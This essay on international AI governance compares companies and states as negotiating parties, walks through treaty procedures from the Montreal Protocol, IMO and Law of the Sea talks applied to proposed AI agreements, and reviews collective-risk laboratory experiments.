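Companies normally cannot be parties to treaties. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law. In 1952 the International Court of Justice held that Iran's 1933 oil concession to the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company was a contract, not a treaty. Some investment treaties let companies bring claims against states, but the states write the terms. If OpenAI signed an international AI agreement, its commitment would be at most a contract, and more likely a pledge.

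International rules usually reach companies through national law. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) points out that the Basel III rules on how much capital banks must hold had force because national regulators enforced them. A state can also act against a company directly. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* reports that US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sanctioned Anthropic under two supply-chain laws in 2026. In June of that year, the government issued an export order against the company. A company can sue, lobby or refuse to sell, but it can't order a government to stop.

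A company cannot order a rival to stop, which helps explain why Amodei wants officials to be able to block unsafe models. He argues that self-regulation isn't enough because a single company that doesn't comply could endanger the public. According to The Decoder's article *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules Anthropic proposed in June 2026 would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

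Companies have some influence over each other without law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says that after a few did so, other companies became much more interested in those practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) generally likes the effect but worries that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about how much recruits care. The method works best for practices that are cheap to copy.

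A state's legal power mostly ends at its border. The US government can bind OpenAI but not the Chinese government, so two governments negotiating with each other are in much the same position as two companies with no government above them. Each government can still promise more than a company could, because it can make its domestic AI developers comply.

Threatening to move abroad gives little leverage to a developer that depends on American chips and data centres. Falling behind its competitors is a more serious danger to it. None of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has kept the lead for long, and freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, Yeni Şafak reports. A company that falls behind may have no business left to protect, whereas a country would still have its territory, its army and its seat at the United Nations. A company's willingness to accept a slowdown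 can therefore change within months, because a pause for everyone helps it when it is losing ground and hurts it when it is catching up.

Chinese developers have a closer relationship with their government. They compete for customers, and Moonshot offers its Kimi K3.1 Pro model at half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. But the Communist Party has committees inside many private firms, and regulators can intervene abruptly. In November 2020 they halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to begin. At a forum, other members might not know whether a Chinese executive was speaking for the company or for Beijing. A Chinese executive's promise might be easier to rely on than an American executive's, but only while Beijing supported it.

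### What each side can hide

A government can require a company to hand over documents and admit inspectors, but nobody can require that of a powerful state. Companies also leak more easily, because an employee who resigns and speaks out risks a lawsuit at worst, while an official who reveals military secrets may go to prison.

A company can hide a lot before anyone asks. Pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to conceal limitations of its 737 Max, and people died as a result, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. Listing on a stock exchange forces a company to publish its finances, but not everything a safety forum would want to know. For example, Anthropic's prospectus did not include its spending on safety research, according to Wang and Soni's *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). The company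 had separately disclosed that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one sample week went to safety.

Evaluators embedded in a company would reveal more than a prospectus does. The company can admit them without revealing anything to its rivals, provided the evaluators keep its secrets. A state has no such neutral outsider to inspect its military AI, because every competent inspector is a citizen of either that state or another one.

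### Anthropic's flotation

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, plus $26 billion in a private sale, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The new shareholders can't outvote the founders, so they can exert pressure mainly through the share price. Staff, who hold an estimated $232 billion of equity, feel that pressure too. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally against Anthropic's trust in a dispute over delaying a model. The trust can be dissolved if all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders agree. On the day the company went public, Amodei promised not to bend to business or political pressure.

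The first evidence came eleven days later, when Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, from November to January at the earliest. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic's shares, which had fallen below their offer price the week before, rose 15.9% that day.

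Investors may have liked the delay, but *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) lists other possible causes, including rumours of strong November revenue and the stock's entry into global MSCI indices, which required index funds to buy the shares. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026) concludes that outsiders can't tell what caused the rise. Finanzen.ch reported that the shares were up 7.8% by late morning in New York, hours before the index change took effect at the close. Forced buying therefore explains the rise less completely, although traders could have bought early in anticipation.

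Anthropic also began waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to build its successor, while Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. UNN attributes the gap to pressure from investors. A simpler explanation is that a company waiting alone loses ground to its rivals, whether or not it has public shareholders. Anthropic was also under commercial pressure before the flotation. In September, it released a new Opus model ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down.

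There is no evidence yet that the flotation has made Anthropic less cautious, but one delay in the first two weeks is only weak evidence that the company will stay cautious. A delay that caused it to miss a revenue target would be a better test. Sharma suggests that before approving a launch, boards ask their finance chiefs to model whether the company could afford a 90-day delay.

### Predictions

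These differences imply several predictions about how forums should work:

1. **Companies will concede on disclosure sooner than on pace.** Admitting evaluators costs a company little if its rivals refuse to, while slowing down alone costs it sales. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to evaluators at once but made limits on pace depend on the rest of the industry. The November delay is a partial exception, though Amodei presents such measures as experiments and not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Rivals that accepted a binding delay while still refusing evaluators would contradict the prediction.
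2. **Companies will defect when a non-member gains ground.** Members should weaken or leave an agreement soon after an outsider releases a strong product, even if the danger hasn't changed. States should be more likely to defect after a change of government or a shift in a rivalry.
3. **Companies will promise quickly and states slowly, but states' promises will last longer once they are law.** Repealing a law takes another vote, while a company can change its policy at one meeting.
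4. **Industry bodies will enforce costly rules mainly where a state can punish companies that stay out.** A body that did this for years with no government behind it would be strong evidence against the prediction.
5. **States will accept inspectors later than companies do.** They should agree soonest where others can already see most of what the inspectors would find, as with missiles that satellites could count.

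The first prediction draws partly on the events of autumn 2026, so those events can't also confirm it. Older industries, where companies had years to keep or break their promises, offer a fairer test.

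## Voting rules, trades and escape clauses that produce compromise

Companies and states often want different things, and a forum's procedures affect how much either loses by giving way. Treaty negotiators have developed many such procedures. Some make decisions harder to block, while others give the parties more to trade or let them postpone or withdraw a concession.

### Who can block a decision

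Under a consensus rule, a decision passes if no member formally objects. A government can therefore let through a text it dislikes without voting for it. The majority gives up its power to outvote the minority and gets a decision that the minority has less reason to ignore. Consensus works badly when a member can block decisions without consequence. The Conference on Disarmament, which decides by consensus, has not produced a treaty since the 1990s.

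If decisions need only a qualified majority, often two-thirds, no single member can veto them. Members accept the votes they lose because the others must do the same when they win. But a state that loses on something important can refuse to ratify the result, so many forums vote only after trying for consensus.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. If its members can't reach consensus on tightening the phase-out schedules, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the change, but that majority must include most of the developing countries voting and most of the others, so neither group can outvote the other. The new schedule binds even the members that voted against it. An AI forum could similarly require a majority of its states and a majority of its companies.

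The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has a rule that takes advantage of governments' slowness. Two-thirds of a treaty's members once had to accept an amendment before it took effect. According to IMO's *Conventions*, none of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 to the 1960 treaty on safety at sea ever received enough acceptances. The agency's later treaties use tacit acceptance instead. For MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships, the IMO describes these steps:

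1. Two-thirds of the members present and voting adopt the amendment. Abstentions don't count.
2. Members then have at least ten months to object.
3. The amendment counts as accepted unless a third of the members object, or members whose fleets make up half of the world's merchant tonnage.
4. Six months later it binds every member except those that objected.

The part of MARPOL on air pollution has 108 members. If two-thirds of them had to accept each amendment, 37 governments could block one by doing nothing. Under tacit acceptance, an amendment takes effect unless at least 36 members, or members whose fleets make up at least half the tonnage, object by the deadline. Reluctant governments accept that silence counts as consent, but they can still opt out without stopping everyone else. Safety amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months.

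Tacit acceptance only works if members agree to use it. In October 2025 the IMO was due to adopt its Net-Zero Framework, which would make ships with highly polluting fuel pay for their excess emissions. Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions* reports that the United States and Saudi Arabia proposed switching to explicit acceptance. The draft's fixed dates assumed tacit acceptance, as BIMCO's *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) explains, so the switch would probably have delayed the rules for years.

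The meeting never voted on the switch. Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year, and the motion passed 57 to 49, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework*. Opponents therefore needed only a simple majority on a procedural motion to delay a treaty amendment that required two-thirds to pass.

In December 2026 members again failed to agree on the framework, and talks will continue in 2027, according to cash.ch's *Kein verschärftes Klimaschutz-Regelwerk für die Schifffahrt* (2026). At the same session they agreed on dates for new rules on ship engines and ballast water, newmoney's *Ο Διεθνής Ναυτιλιακός Οργανισμός (ΙΜΟ) βάζει στο τραπέζι νέο πλαίσιο* reports. Tacit acceptance seems to suit technical updates better than rules that move large sums of money. A new threshold for testing AI models could prevent a company from launching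 a product, even though it would look like a technical update.

An AI forum that copied the tonnage rule would also have to decide how to measure a member's size. If it used computing power, the United States alone could block any amendment.

### One text and its brackets

Negotiators usually work from a single draft and put the words they disagree about in square brackets. A clause on AI testing might read:

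"A developer [shall] [should] give an approved laboratory access to a model [thirty] [sixty] days before release [unless a national authority has already tested it]."

Depending on which bracketed words delegates keep, the clause can still become eight different sentences. Delegates concede by letting the chair delete words they prefer, usually in return for a deletion elsewhere. Adding a bracket is easy, but removing one requires everyone's consent. At the plastics treaty talks in Geneva in August 2025, delegates added brackets until the chair issued a draft with fewer of them, which many delegates rejected because it left out limits on production.

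A chair can also write a clean text from the start. The Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea (1973–1982) tried this in its third session. According to Lake's *Report on the Third Session of the U.N. Conference*, after six weeks of deadlock delegates asked the chairmen of the three committees to prepare a single negotiating text that reflected, as far as possible, all the views expressed. Governments gave up control of the draft, but their delegates left the session with one.

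When the chair issues a clean text, a delegation that dislikes a clause has to win support for changing it, whereas in a bracketed text it only has to keep its bracket. The conference later made this explicit by requiring widespread and substantial support for any revision. The method gives the chair a lot of influence, so it depends on members trusting the chair. An AI forum that included companies might struggle to find a chair whom Washington, Beijing and several competing developers all considered neutral.

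### Package deals

In a package deal, members settle several issues together, so that each loses on some and gains on others. The Law of the Sea conference had 25 agenda items and 164 participating states, according to an outline by Koh, its last president. The United Nations (2014) explains that members recognised that majority votes alone would not create a lasting legal regime on such important issues. They therefore adopted rules of procedure in 1974 that committed them to a package deal and to consensus.

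Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, coastal states got control of the fish and oil within 200 nautical miles of their shores. The naval powers accepted this and 12-mile territorial waters in return for guaranteed passage through straits for their ships, submarines and aircraft. Many developing countries, which had neither large navies nor much offshore oil, got an international authority to control deep-seabed mining.

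The conference also had rules to protect the package from late changes. Members could not vote on a matter of substance until they had exhausted every effort at consensus. By 15 April 1982 they had submitted 30 amendments, according to the United Nations' *168th Plenary meeting* (1982). Koh put off the votes and used the time to seek general agreement, as the United Nations' *174th Plenary meeting* (1982) shows. Sponsors withdrew most of the amendments, and the conference rejected the few that came to a vote.

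It then adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against, mainly because of the seabed rules, and has never ratified. The Clinton administration chose to abide by the convention when it came into force in 1994, according to David and Digeser's *The United States and the Law of the Sea Treaty*. By then other states had agreed to rewrite the seabed chapter to meet American objections. The United States also claims the navigation rights as customary law, so it kept the rights it had bargained for without joining. A package can't prevent this if it includes benefits that outsiders can enjoy anyway. In AI, outsiders could use published testing methods but not a shared laboratory.

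The conference took nine years, which Koh attributes partly to the linking of issues. A package on frontier AI would have to be much smaller because developers replace their models quickly.

Bundling issues produces compromise only when some parties will give up something on one issue to gain on another. The IMO had bundled three routine amendments with its Net-Zero Framework, including one that created an emission control area in the North-East Atlantic. None of the framework's opponents wanted these "hostage" amendments, as BIMCO called them, enough to drop their opposition, so the amendments stalled too. Members adopted them separately in spring 2026 (IMO, *Report Of The Marine Environment Protection Committee On Its Eighty Fourth Session*, 2026).

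### Payments, delays and exemptions

Members with nothing suitable to trade can offer each other side payments in the form of money, technology or access. The Montreal Protocol is probably the best-known example. Rich countries had produced most of the ozone-depleting chemicals, but large developing countries were about to need far more refrigerators, which used them. China and India did not join at first.

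The protocol's terms for developing countries had several parts:

- **A grace period.** Countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person of the main chemicals could delay each step by ten years.
- **The Multilateral Fund.** Since an amendment in 1990, richer members have paid the "agreed incremental costs" of switching. If converting a refrigerator factory costs $1 million and the new process saves $200,000, the fund pays up to $800,000. Developing countries hold seven of the 14 seats on its executive committee.
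- **Protection against non-payment.** A developing country that can't meet its obligations because the money or technology has not arrived can notify the other members, who must then decide what to do. They can't start non-compliance proceedings against it in the meantime.

China joined the Montreal Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries gave up growth in a cheap technology in return for money from rich countries and more time to comply. The protocol also restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members, which made staying out more expensive.

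Exemptions made the ban easier for everyone to accept. A use qualifies as essential if health, safety or the functioning of society depends on it and no feasible alternative exists. Asthma inhalers qualified for years. Panels of scientists and engineers advise on whether a substitute exists, so a government that gives up an exemption can say it is following the evidence rather than a rival's demands.

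These concessions can also go wrong. Payments reward countries for exaggerating their costs or waiting to join, and exemptions can last a long time. American strawberry growers used the pesticide methyl bromide under exemptions until 2016, eleven years after the general phase-out ended in rich countries. Cheating is possible even with the fund. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical had been rising since about 2012, and later research traced much of the increase to eastern China.

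The shipping and AI proposals borrow from this model. The IMO's framework would create a fund to reward cleaner ships, train people in developing countries and help vulnerable states. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report whose lead contributors work in Beijing and Cambridge, proposes AI development funds and technology transfer. A side payment to a company might be free computing time for safety tests, or faster approval for models that pass them.

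Compensation could cost much more for AI than in the ozone case. Manufacturers could replace the banned chemicals and sell much the same refrigerator, but a developer that gives up a dangerous capability may have no safe substitute to sell.

### Leaving the hard part for later

States that can't agree on limits can first agree on a framework treaty, which sets up meetings and research, and add protocols with firm obligations later. The Vienna Convention of 1985 required no cuts in ozone-depleting emissions, but the Montreal Protocol added binding limits two years later. The states that wanted cuts had accepted a delay in return for the reluctant states' agreement that the problem deserved a permanent process.

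The second step may never come. The 1972 ban on biological weapons has no inspection system, and talks on a protocol to add one collapsed in 2001. Finke also notes that ozone depletion was slow and roughly linear, while AI development is fast and exponential. He would therefore reverse the order for AI, so that states accept limits on computing power at once and later settle the conditions for relaxing them.

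Negotiators can also postpone a dispute by choosing wording that each side can interpret its own way. In 2023, IMO members agreed to bring shipping's net emissions to zero "by or around" 2050. They also set a checkpoint for 2040 of at least 70% below the 2008 level, "striving for" 80%, so each side could quote the number it preferred. Such wording is easy to accept at the time, but the disagreement returns when somebody has to apply it. Two years later, the same members could not agree on what a polluting ship should pay.

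Vague wording can still be useful if it keeps the parties talking or covers a case that may never arise. It is riskier in a rule that triggers AI testing, because a developer with a nearly finished model needs to know whether the model must be tested.

### Ways out

An escape clause lets a party suspend or withdraw from an obligation under stated conditions. A wary government accepts limits it might otherwise refuse, and in exchange the other parties accept that the limits may not last. Many arms control treaties allow a state to withdraw if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, and in practice each state decides for itself whether that has happened.

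Two proposals for limiting AI have very different exit terms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) drafts a full treaty that would ban AI training above a set amount of computing. Finke analyses how states might leave or relax such a treaty.

| Agreement | Duration | Notice to leave | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
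| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least 14 years | 2 years | Japan gave notice, which ended it for everyone |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | 6 months | The United States left in 2002 |
| New START, 2010 | 10 years, plus up to 5 | 3 months | Russia suspended participation in 2023; now expired |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Unlimited | 1 year, after the first 3 years | The United States left twice |
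| Scher and colleagues' draft | Unlimited | 12 months | Proposal only |
| Finke's recommendation | 5 years, plus 2 if members agree | 4 months | Proposal only |

Finke bases the four-month notice period on how quickly a country outside the agreement could catch up. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and members would want to be free to respond by the time a rival finished one. The period is fairly short, as only 28% of the 86 international agreements in a study he cites had notice periods of four months or less.

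Scher and colleagues instead want the withdrawal period to be long enough to make sure a departing state can't build superintelligence. During the 12 months, that state would have to hand over its large clusters of AI chips or disable them permanently. It would also remain subject to sabotage or military strikes if it then tried to build superintelligence. A government might decide not to join because it would remain so constrained after leaving.

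A sunset clause ends an agreement on a fixed date unless members renew it, whereas at a review conference members assess how a treaty with no end date is working. Scher and colleagues propose reviews every three years, but the limits would stay in place until the treaty's governing council agreed by consensus to relax them. Under Finke's plan, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The agreement would end if, after five years, members had agreed on neither the conditions nor a two-year extension.

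The consensus rule therefore favours whoever prefers the default. A single council member can block any relaxation of the limits in a treaty with no end date, or end the limits in a treaty with a sunset clause by refusing to extend it. A sunset clause makes signing less frightening, but Finke warns that developers who expect no renewal could spend the last years preparing to race, and that lobbyists would concentrate on the renewal date.

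### Wide membership or strong terms

The more parties a forum has to satisfy, the weaker its terms tend to be. Suppose five developers of equal size would accept at most 10, 20, 30, 40 and 60 days of outside testing for each new model. If all five have to agree, they settle on 10 days each, or 50 in total. If the two most reluctant stay out, the other three can agree on 30 days each, or 90 in total, but the two that stayed out do no outside testing.

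The safer outcome depends on the danger. If each day of testing removes a bit of risk, 90 days are better than 50. If a single untested model could cause the disaster, ten days for everyone may be better. The smaller group may also be less stable, because outsiders can release models sooner and take its customers.

Shipping has a version of this problem. The European Union and Britain already have rules similar to the Net-Zero Framework, so European shipowners face stricter requirements than their competitors. The German shipowners' association supported the global framework partly for that reason, cash.ch reports. A strict club can thus lead its own companies to support a wider deal, but it can also lead them to lobby to leave the club.

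The Montreal Protocol has both strong terms and 198 members because it gave poorer countries more time and money and made trade harder for non-members. Scher and colleagues propose a similar trade restriction, which would by default bar non-members from buying AI chips. That threat would be weaker against China, which makes some of its own chips.

### Dispute procedures in the AI proposals

Even with precise terms, members will sometimes suspect each other of breaking them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a detailed procedure for this:

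1. The suspicious state asks the other for an explanation, due within ten days.
2. If the answer doesn't satisfy it, it can ask the 41-member Executive Council to obtain one, again within ten days. The Council can have experts examine the matter.
3. If the doubt remains 60 days after it went to the Council, the state can request a special session of all members.
4. It can also demand a challenge inspection of a suspected site without going through the earlier steps. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council vote within 12 hours to stop it.

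Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state accused of a violation gives up the right to refuse a challenge inspection. In return, it can shield secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, and the Executive Council can stop abusive requests. No state demanded a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Members may have resolved their doubts more quietly, or they may have feared the embarrassment of finding nothing.

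Article XI of Scher and colleagues' draft copies the first step with shorter deadlines. The accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that fails, the complaint goes to an Executive Council, which can order more monitoring, make a state give up hardware or call for sanctions. Scher and colleagues chose five days because digital developments spread quickly, and they think even that may be too slow.

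The draft treaty is weaker on inspections than the chemical weapons treaty it is modelled on. A challenge inspection needs the consensus of the Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own sites. Under the chemical weapons treaty, an accused state needs many allies to block an inspection. The draft partly makes up for this by providing for continuous monitoring of declared data centres and letting both powers use their own intelligence. Other countries could file complaints but could not vote on them unless the Council admitted those countries as members. The Council could also amend the treaty for everyone.

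The World Internet Conference report proposes mediation and binding arbitration that governments, companies, researchers and the public could all use. Its precedents include the World Trade Organization and the York-Antwerp Rules, which divide losses among the owners of a ship and its cargo when, for example, the crew throws some cargo overboard to save the ship. Companies would have standing of their own, which they lack in Scher and colleagues' draft. But the recommendation is brief and sets no deadlines, and Beijing and Washington seem very unlikely to let a foreign company take them to binding arbitration over a military AI model.

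Finke leaves open what should happen when members disagree about whether a withdrawal is legitimate. Such a disagreement arose after North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and the United States still considers North Korea in violation.

No government has adopted any of these AI proposals. They are useful for spotting problems in advance, but they provide no evidence that the procedures would settle a real dispute.

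### A package for five parties

An invented dispute can show how a package of deals works when no single deal would. Two states and three companies disagree about which capability should trigger outside testing. The companies currently send a model for outside testing only if it can break into a well-defended network unaided. Norland, a state with most of the advanced chips, wants testing for any model that can break into a poorly defended network. Sorland, the other state, is trying to catch up. Among the companies, Alder again wants more testing, Birch again needs revenue, and Cedar is small and based in Sorland.

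A forum that requires consensus has three proposals before it:

- **Lower trigger.** Companies send models for outside testing at the lower capability level.
- **One test.** A model that passes in one country can go on sale in both, so each state gives up its own second look.
- **Shared fund.** Norland and Alder pay for a laboratory that Sorland's officials and small developers can use.

The values below are relative to no deal, and each party rejects anything that leaves it below zero.

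| Party | Lower trigger | One test | Shared fund | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norland | +7 | −3 | −2 | +2 |
| Sorland | −2 | −1 | +4 | +1 |
| Alder | +2 | +3 | −2 | +3 |
| Birch | −4 | +6 | −1 | +1 |
| Cedar | −2 | +1 | +3 | +2 |

Each proposal fails by itself. Sorland, Birch and Cedar object to the lower trigger, both states object to the single test, and Norland, Alder and Birch object to the fund. No pair passes either. Sorland ends up at −3 without the fund, Birch at −5 without the single test, and Norland at −5 without the lower trigger. But all five gain from the full package, which would also count as a pre-crisis settlement because the companies would test models they now release without outside testing.

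Compromising on the main issue by setting the trigger halfway between the two levels would make things worse. If that halved the numbers in the first column, Norland would gain only 3.5 from the trigger and lose 5 on the other issues, so it would reject the deal. Norland makes its other concessions only because it gets the trigger it wants.

The order in which the proposals take effect also matters. If the two states granted the single test first as a gesture of goodwill, Birch would have its gain of 6 and no reason to accept the other two proposals, which would leave it 5 worse off. The forum could avoid this by having all three take effect on the same day. Sorland and Cedar would also need protection in case Norland's legislature refused to pay for the fund. A clause like the Montreal Protocol's could suspend their testing obligations until the money arrived.

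In a real forum, nobody would see this table. Birch could exaggerate, saying that it loses 6 from the lower trigger instead of 4, which would put its total at −1, and ask for compensation. Alder gains enough to compensate Birch. But if Sorland and Cedar exaggerated too, the five might conclude that no package would satisfy them all and end the talks.

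## Laboratory experiments and simulation exercises

No government has tried the AI procedures described above, but researchers have studied simpler versions of the same problem in the laboratory. In most of these experiments, members of a group can each give up some money to prevent a disaster but would prefer the others to pay.

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced a game that later experimenters adapted. Six students each started with €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account. If the account held at least €120 at the end, the players kept whatever money they had left. If it held less, they lost that money with a probability they knew from the start.

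Ten groups played at each of three levels of risk. At 90% risk, five groups reached the target and the other five came close. At 50%, only one group reached it, and at 10%, none did.

The groups that failed at a 10% risk acted reasonably. A player who gives €2 every round finishes with €20. If nobody gives anything, each player finishes with an average of €36 at a 10% risk, €20 at 50% and €4 at 90%. The target was therefore clearly worth reaching only at the highest risk, and even then half the groups missed it. The players also agreed about the odds because the experimenters announced them, whereas AI developers have no agreed figure.

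### When nobody knows where the danger starts

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had 400 students play a game in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to 20 poker chips. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the other ten cost €1 each. Each contributed chip paid €0.05 to every member of the group. If the group contributed fewer chips than a threshold, each member lost about €15. Before contributing, the players proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but neither was binding.

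Half the groups knew the threshold was 150 chips. The others knew only that it lay between 100 and 200, and a computerised wheel picked the number after they had contributed. Barrett and Dannenberg also varied whether the players knew the exact size of the loss.

| Threshold | Loss per player | Proposed target | Total pledged | Total contributed | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
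| 150 | €15 | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

(Chips are group averages.)

With a known threshold, a player whose nine partners give 15 chips each can prevent a €15 loss by also giving 15, which costs €6. With an unknown threshold, each chip above 100 lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. An expensive chip costs €1 but is worth only €0.20 to the player who gives it: €0.15 from the lower risk and the €0.05 that every chip returns. It is worth €2 to the group, so everyone would be better off if everyone gave all 20 chips.

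Players who didn't know the threshold promised slightly more than the others but gave only about half of what they had promised. More than three-quarters of them broke their pledges, compared with 2% of those who knew the threshold. When groups with a known threshold failed, it was because a single player gave far less than promised. A forum that needs every member's cooperation could fail in the same way.

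AI developers are closer to the groups with an unknown threshold, since nobody knows which capability would make a disaster likely. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not matter in the experiment, which might suggest that a forum needn't settle how bad an AI disaster would be. But every player knew the loss would be at least €10, whereas some people in the AI debate doubt there will be any disaster at all.

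Later experiments have found the same pattern, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. An uncertain threshold still leads to more cooperation than no threshold, so vague warnings may do some good.

A forum could set its own threshold, such as a capability that triggers outside testing. Crossing it wouldn't automatically hurt anyone, so members would have to attach a penalty. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest trade restrictions like those in the Montreal Protocol, or technical standards that become more useful as more countries adopt them.

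### Unequal players and non-binding promises

*Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2011) adapted Milinski's game for 240 students, with a 50% risk of losing everything. This time a computer chose the contributions in the first three rounds. In half the groups, it took €2 a round from everyone. In the rest, it took €4 a round from three players and nothing from the other three, so the "rich" players began the fourth round with €40 and the "poor" ones with €28. Some groups could also announce non-binding plans twice during the game.

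| | No announcements | Announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Equal groups that reached the target | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal groups that reached the target | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

With only ten groups in each condition, these differences are less reliable than they look. If inequality had no effect, a gap as large as five to two would turn up by chance about one time in six. The rise from two to six among unequal groups is better evidence, but chance alone would produce a rise that large about one time in twelve.

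Tavoni's players mostly did what they had announced, unlike those in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment who faced an unknown threshold, probably because Tavoni's players knew the target. An announcement helps players coordinate when each wants to contribute as long as the others do, but when each gains by underpaying, it is just a way to get others to pay more. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that, in a similar game with a known target, messages about players' mood and expectations improved the results but did not change the behaviour of genuine free riders.

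In the unequal groups that succeeded, rich players gave an average of €3.17 in the first round they controlled, compared with €2.06 in the groups that failed. By the end of the game, rich and poor players in the successful groups had each given about €20, while in the failed groups the rich had given less than the poor. The rich players' early generosity may have persuaded the poor players to keep giving, or the successful groups may have contained more generous people.

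The players also disagreed about what was fair. Afterwards, 90% of the poor players said the rich should contribute more during the rounds they controlled, but only 62% of the rich agreed. If AI talks work the same way, the countries and companies with the most computing power would have to make the first concessions and would be the hardest to convince that they should.

The equal groups without announcements succeeded five times out of ten, while only one of Milinski's ten groups did so at the same 50% risk. The forced start may explain part of the difference, because each player had already paid €6 after the first three rounds. Reaching the target would then leave a player with €20, while contributing nothing more would leave an average of €17. A forum that gets small contributions early can therefore make later ones more worthwhile, if the early ones count towards the same goal. Sharing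 incident reports, for example, would have to make a later testing agreement cheaper or more useful.

### Voting for an enforcer

In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) let players create a body that could force a player to contribute. Nobody had this power in the games described so far. Groups of four played 20 rounds, and each player received 20 points per round. Each point a player put into a common pot returned 0.4 points to each of the four, so the group received 1.6 points in total but the contributor lost a net 0.6.

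At the start of each round, players could volunteer for a body that made its members contribute all 20 of their points to a shared pot. The volunteers then voted, and the body formed only if they all agreed. Its members split a running cost of 2 points. Anyone who stayed out could keep their points and still collect a share of the pot.

Each member of a body of three earns 23.3 points, more than the 20 each player earns if nobody contributes, while the outsider earns 44. If all four join, each earns 31.5. A purely selfish player would rather be the outsider, but would still vote for a body of three if the alternative was no body at all.

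At least one player volunteered in every round, but the volunteers set up a body only 43% of the time. Of the 95 bodies they created, 79 included all four players and 15 included three. In a second version, each point contributed returned 0.65 points to every player, which made small bodies more profitable. In this version, players set up a body about 60% of the time, and 90 of the 132 bodies still included all four players. Many players gave up a gain of their own to prevent an outsider from gaining much more.

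The same could happen in any AI body that leaves out a major developer. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic might all be better off with strict common rules even if Meta stayed out, but still reject the rules because Meta would benefit without following them. Requiring a unanimous vote made such refusals more likely.

The players got better at forming bodies over time. In the last rounds, between 70% and 100% of the groups had one, and the whole increase came from bodies that included all four players. Because the same people met 20 times, they could learn that holding out for full membership sometimes worked. But Kosfeld and colleagues made enforcement perfect and almost free, which it is not in any AI forum. The computer took the members' points automatically. In an additional version, members could cheat but were always punished, and the results were similar except that players learned more slowly.

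### Pledges under review

Members of a forum without an enforcer can still announce what they will do and let the others judge them. This method is called pledge and review. The Paris Agreement on climate change relies on it, and the White House accord has been similar so far.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, tested pledge and review on 195 students in groups of five. Each player had 20 chips, five cheap and 15 expensive. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, every member was certain to lose €20. The risk fell steadily above 50 chips and reached zero at 100. The players chose a group target, made pledges and then contributed in two stages.

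In some groups the players graded each other from 1 to 6, as German schools do. They gave the grades after the pledges, between the two stages or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's pay.

Groups with a review set higher targets and made higher pledges. When the review came after the pledges or halfway through, they contributed about as much as groups without one. When it came at the end, contributions were 19% higher than without a review, and the average risk of disaster was 62% instead of 84%. This difference fell just short of statistical significance, so it may be due to chance.

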